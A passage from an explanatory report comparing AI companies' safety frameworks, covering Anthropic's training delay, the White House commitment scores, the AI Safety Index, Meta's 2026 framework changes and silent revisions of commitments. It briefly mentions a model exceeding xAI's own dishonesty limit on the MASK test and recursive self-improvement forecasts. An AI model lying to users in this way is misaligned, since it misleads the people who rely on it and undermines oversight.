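Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, so when it starts pretraining in January it can use better methods than it had in November, which may make up for much of the delay. Rivals also continue their work, and one of them might reach a dangerous capability first. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions and covers only the training delay, not the other measures. It also leaves out the main benefit Amodei claims, that Anthropic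 will have stronger security and alignment when it trains the model. Even so, a six-week delay at one company gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare.

### Critics of the pace

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing Anthropic's training schedule. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. The staff transfers also make it less likely that the delay was only for show, because moving more than 100 engineers off capabilities work would set that work back.

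A more basic complaint is that Anthropic should slow down far more. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it. He also pointed out that "the labs could choose to stop".

Amodei replies that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic stopped believing this, he says, it would stop. Roger Dearnaley, who defended the company in the comments on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then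 Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The argument works against a permanent halt, but it doesn't show that six weeks is the right length for a delay. If American rivals are a few months behind and Chinese ones 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, Anthropic could wait somewhat longer without losing its lead. The numbers also depend on the assumption that Anthropic is considerably safer than its competitors. The contractor chats and the summer's incidents don't disprove that, since other companies have had failures too, but they are a reason for someone other than Anthropic to make the comparison.

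Anthropic's policy required very little of the restraint the company showed between April and November. It did require the August report, including an honest account of several failures. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview, paused training in the summer, gave METR access and took the steps of 30 November. It can reverse any of these choices without amending its policy.

Amodei wants the law to require more than Anthropic's policy does. According to Ortutay, one proposal in the November essay would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless they improve safety and security to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, and it fits the company's argument that a pause makes sense only if its rivals must pause too.

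## What comparisons across companies find

Several groups of researchers have each scored AI companies against a common list of promises or good practices. The scores are mostly low, but they measure different things, and none directly measures whether a company followed its own safety framework.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights and reporting publicly on risks. The 16 companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI.

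*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earns a point for each indicator that its public documents show it had met by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, had the lowest score, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

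Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Of the 16 companies, three earned two of the three available points, eleven earned none, and the other two can only have earned one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, averaging 92%. But many got these points because they don't make audio or images. The area was worth up to four points, the same as Apple's total score.

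### How a disclosure becomes a point

One of the three indicators on model weights is an "insider threat detection program", a system for spotting employees who might steal a model. To score it, the researchers collected each company's main documents and used an AI search tool to find more. Two researchers then scored every company separately and justified each score with a quotation. Across all the indicators, the two agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

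Only Anthropic earned the insider point, because its security standard mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI got a zero because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of such a programme, though OpenAI may still have had one.

The 53% is the share of promises that companies have shown they kept, and the share they actually kept may be higher. A company with 20 people watching for insider theft would score zero if it kept quiet about them to avoid helping a thief, while a company that published a paragraph about a programme run by one part-time employee would score one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. They argue, reasonably, that companies that make such prominent public promises should also publish evidence of keeping them.

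A point is also weak evidence of quality. In May 2025, after the study's cut-off date, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect against insiders, as described earlier. Anthropic would probably have earned the point anyway, because it still had a programme.

The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws has the same weakness. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The wording on rewards was so vague that Google, Microsoft and Meta could meet the commitment with schemes that excluded jailbreaks.

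### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute gathered the evidence from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. It averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table gives the overall results and the results for two of the six areas.

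| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| **xAI** | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
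| **Mistral** | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

No company scored higher than a C+. The letter grades make some small differences look large, though. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether all seven gave Anthropic a C+ or some gave it a B and others a D. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 of their scores with reasons.

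The index's most important finding for safety frameworks is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The finding is broadly right, but it groups together very different changes. Anthropic removed a general promise to pause. OpenAI added a competitor clause but kept its rule about halting development at the Critical level. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, found that Google DeepMind's September 2025 version let the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond its competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The previous version had no such provision.

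The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's delay to Astra, its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, or Anthropic's pauses later in the year.

### The institute's position and Mistral's objection

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral on AI. It organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin works. Calvin criticised Google and OpenAI over the disputed releases described earlier.

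This casts more doubt on the grades than on the finding about pauses. Anyone can check that finding by comparing two versions of a framework, but there is no agreed standard for what deserves a C. A panel less worried about AI might have given the same companies Bs, though it would probably still have ranked Anthropic above DeepSeek.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

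A company that releases its model weights can't monitor how people use them, so it will do badly on any indicator that rewards monitoring. But it can still publish a safety framework. Meta published one in 2025 while planning to keep releasing open models, and Mistral had promised one in Seoul. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward.

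### What Meta changed

Meta's first framework, Meta (2025), dates from February 2025. The company replaced it on 7 April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical models** | "Stop development" until Meta has identified adequate safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations", if the risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| **High models** | "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
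| **Test for a Critical model** | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Developing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, or it meets a test close to the old one |
| **Staff access to Critical models** | "a small number of experts" | "heightened access controls" |
| **Areas of danger** | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

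The change from "stop" to "develop" is smaller than it looks, because the old rule was less strict than its label. Under the old rule, Meta would pause a Critical model while it investigated whether any other obstacle stood in the way of a catastrophe. If it found one, it could add that obstacle to its framework and lower the model's rating. Under both versions, Meta is supposed to reduce the risk from High models to moderate, but the old one also flatly ruled out releasing any model that Meta's tests rated High.

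The main loss is the requirement to stop work automatically. In 2025, Meta had to halt work on a Critical model before looking for safeguards. Now it can keep working if it decides that the risks are acceptable. However, the old rule let work resume once Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards, whereas elsewhere in the new text Meta promises to have them in place and tested.

The new trigger is also much easier to meet. Under the old definition, a model was Critical only if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had already released a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, an equally capable Meta model would not have been Critical, because the attacker could use the rival's. Under the new definition, Meta's model could "substantially contribute" to an attack whatever the rival had done, so Meta would have to rate it at least High.

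Meta also gave example figures, including a minimum score of 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used, for models above a certain level of ability. If the score is the share of answers without a lie, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases, which is looser than xAI's abandoned limit of 50%. On one test of biological questions, Meta wants safe answers at least 80% of the time, but only 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. These limits are generous, but outsiders can compare them with Meta's results.

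Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version of its framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That fairly describes the framework's coverage and detail. Meta now names the officials who decide, promises a safety report with each frontier release, and plans to protect employees who report violations. The phrase does not describe the loss of the automatic stop very well, although Meta listed that change openly in its change log. Meta announced the framework together with the safety report for a model called Muse Spark, so it changed its rules around the time of a release, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Outsiders would need to know how Muse Spark rated under the 2025 thresholds to tell whether the old rules would have held it back.

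### Scoring the documents

Two academic studies look only at the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from before the company dropped its pause commitment.

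Those marks are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades more experience. A fairer comparison may be the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This suggests that companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. SaferAI, which employs most of the authors, had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The authors disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

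Stelling and colleagues gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". This makes sense if the aim is to hold companies to account, but it also rewards a company for making a firm promise it doesn't intend to keep. They warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises mainly for reputation. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. Doing so would presumably improve Anthropic's grade whether or not the company would ever pause.

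Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, just under half of all changes were for the worse.

Companies often failed to mention these changes. Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, they would not. The figure falls to 30% if a vague reference to the right group of commitments counts as a mention. On the stricter measure, companies left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable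 external research and government access" to its models. By 2025 only an optional provision on outside testing remained, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

Zhu does not conclude that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they added. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because Zhu did the first round of classification with Claude, which one of the seven companies makes, and no other person checked it independently. AI models that repeated the classification often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, though they largely agreed on which commitments had weakened.

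Meta is an exception in Zhu's results. Of the 81 changes in the 2026 revision of Meta's framework, 57 were new commitments, 13 were stronger and 11 were weaker. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless listed Meta among the companies that had retreated. Both assessments can be right, because Zhu counts the loss of an automatic stop the same as a small change to a reporting rule.

### Document, disclosure and compliance

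People often cite these studies as if they all measured how safely a company behaves. They really concern three different things.

| What a study can measure | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the document** (Stelling and colleagues) | How specific and firm the written promises are | The company may ignore them |
| **Disclosure** (Wang and colleagues) | What the company has shown the public | The company may do more than it publishes, or do it badly |
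| **Compliance** (no study of all the main developers) | Whether the company did what its rules required at the time | The rules may be too weak |

The AI Safety Index combines the first two with some evidence about conduct. This can produce odd results, such as the D- for safety frameworks given to Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published framework. The institute says those grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. Rankings also depend on the measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were more explicit, while the institute put Google well ahead based on a wider range of evidence.

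A company can do well on one measure and badly on another. xAI did well on clarity and disclosure because it set a clear limit on dishonesty and published its coding model's score, but it broke that limit. Anthropic leads every one of these rankings of safety frameworks, yet its biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, which nobody could have found out by reading its policy.

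To measure compliance, somebody has to look inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders do little of this checking and that it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. According to that paper, developers can currently heavily influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and whether the results are published. METR's reviews of Anthropic and the outside assessors now working at OpenAI are a start, but each covers only part of one company's work.

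Auditors would also need the right version of the rules. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text without giving it a new version number. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes, but readers can't check it against the old text.

### What companies would have done anyway

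Even a perfect compliance audit would not show whether a framework had changed a release, because a company may follow a rule that only requires what it already wanted to do.

Suppose Company A scores 80% on its commitments but would have scored 75% without making them, while Company B scores 50% but would have scored 20%. The commitments raised B's score by 30 points and A's by only 5, even though A has the higher score. A scorecard can't show this difference because it doesn't include the scores the companies would have had without the commitments.

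Comparing companies that made promises with companies that didn't can't isolate the effect of the promises, because the companies also differ in other ways. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House asked for. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, but they also differ from OpenAI in their resources, their home countries' laws and their approach to open models.

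Comparisons over time can be even more misleading. Testers reportedly had far less time with o3 than with GPT-4, which OpenAI released before it had a framework. In the meantime, competition had increased and OpenAI had automated much of the work, so the difference is not good evidence that the framework shortened the tests.

Scorecards also leave out two of the main ways a framework could work. A company may drop a dangerous model before anyone outside hears of it, or it may prepare safeguards early enough to avoid a delay, as Anthropic did before Opus 4. In both cases the framework would have made a difference without causing a late release that outsiders could count.

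Better evidence would have to come from records made before the decision, such as the planned launch date, the safeguards the product team first proposed, and the changes the safety committee requested. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate, so an auditor would need to check the reports against the original launch plans.
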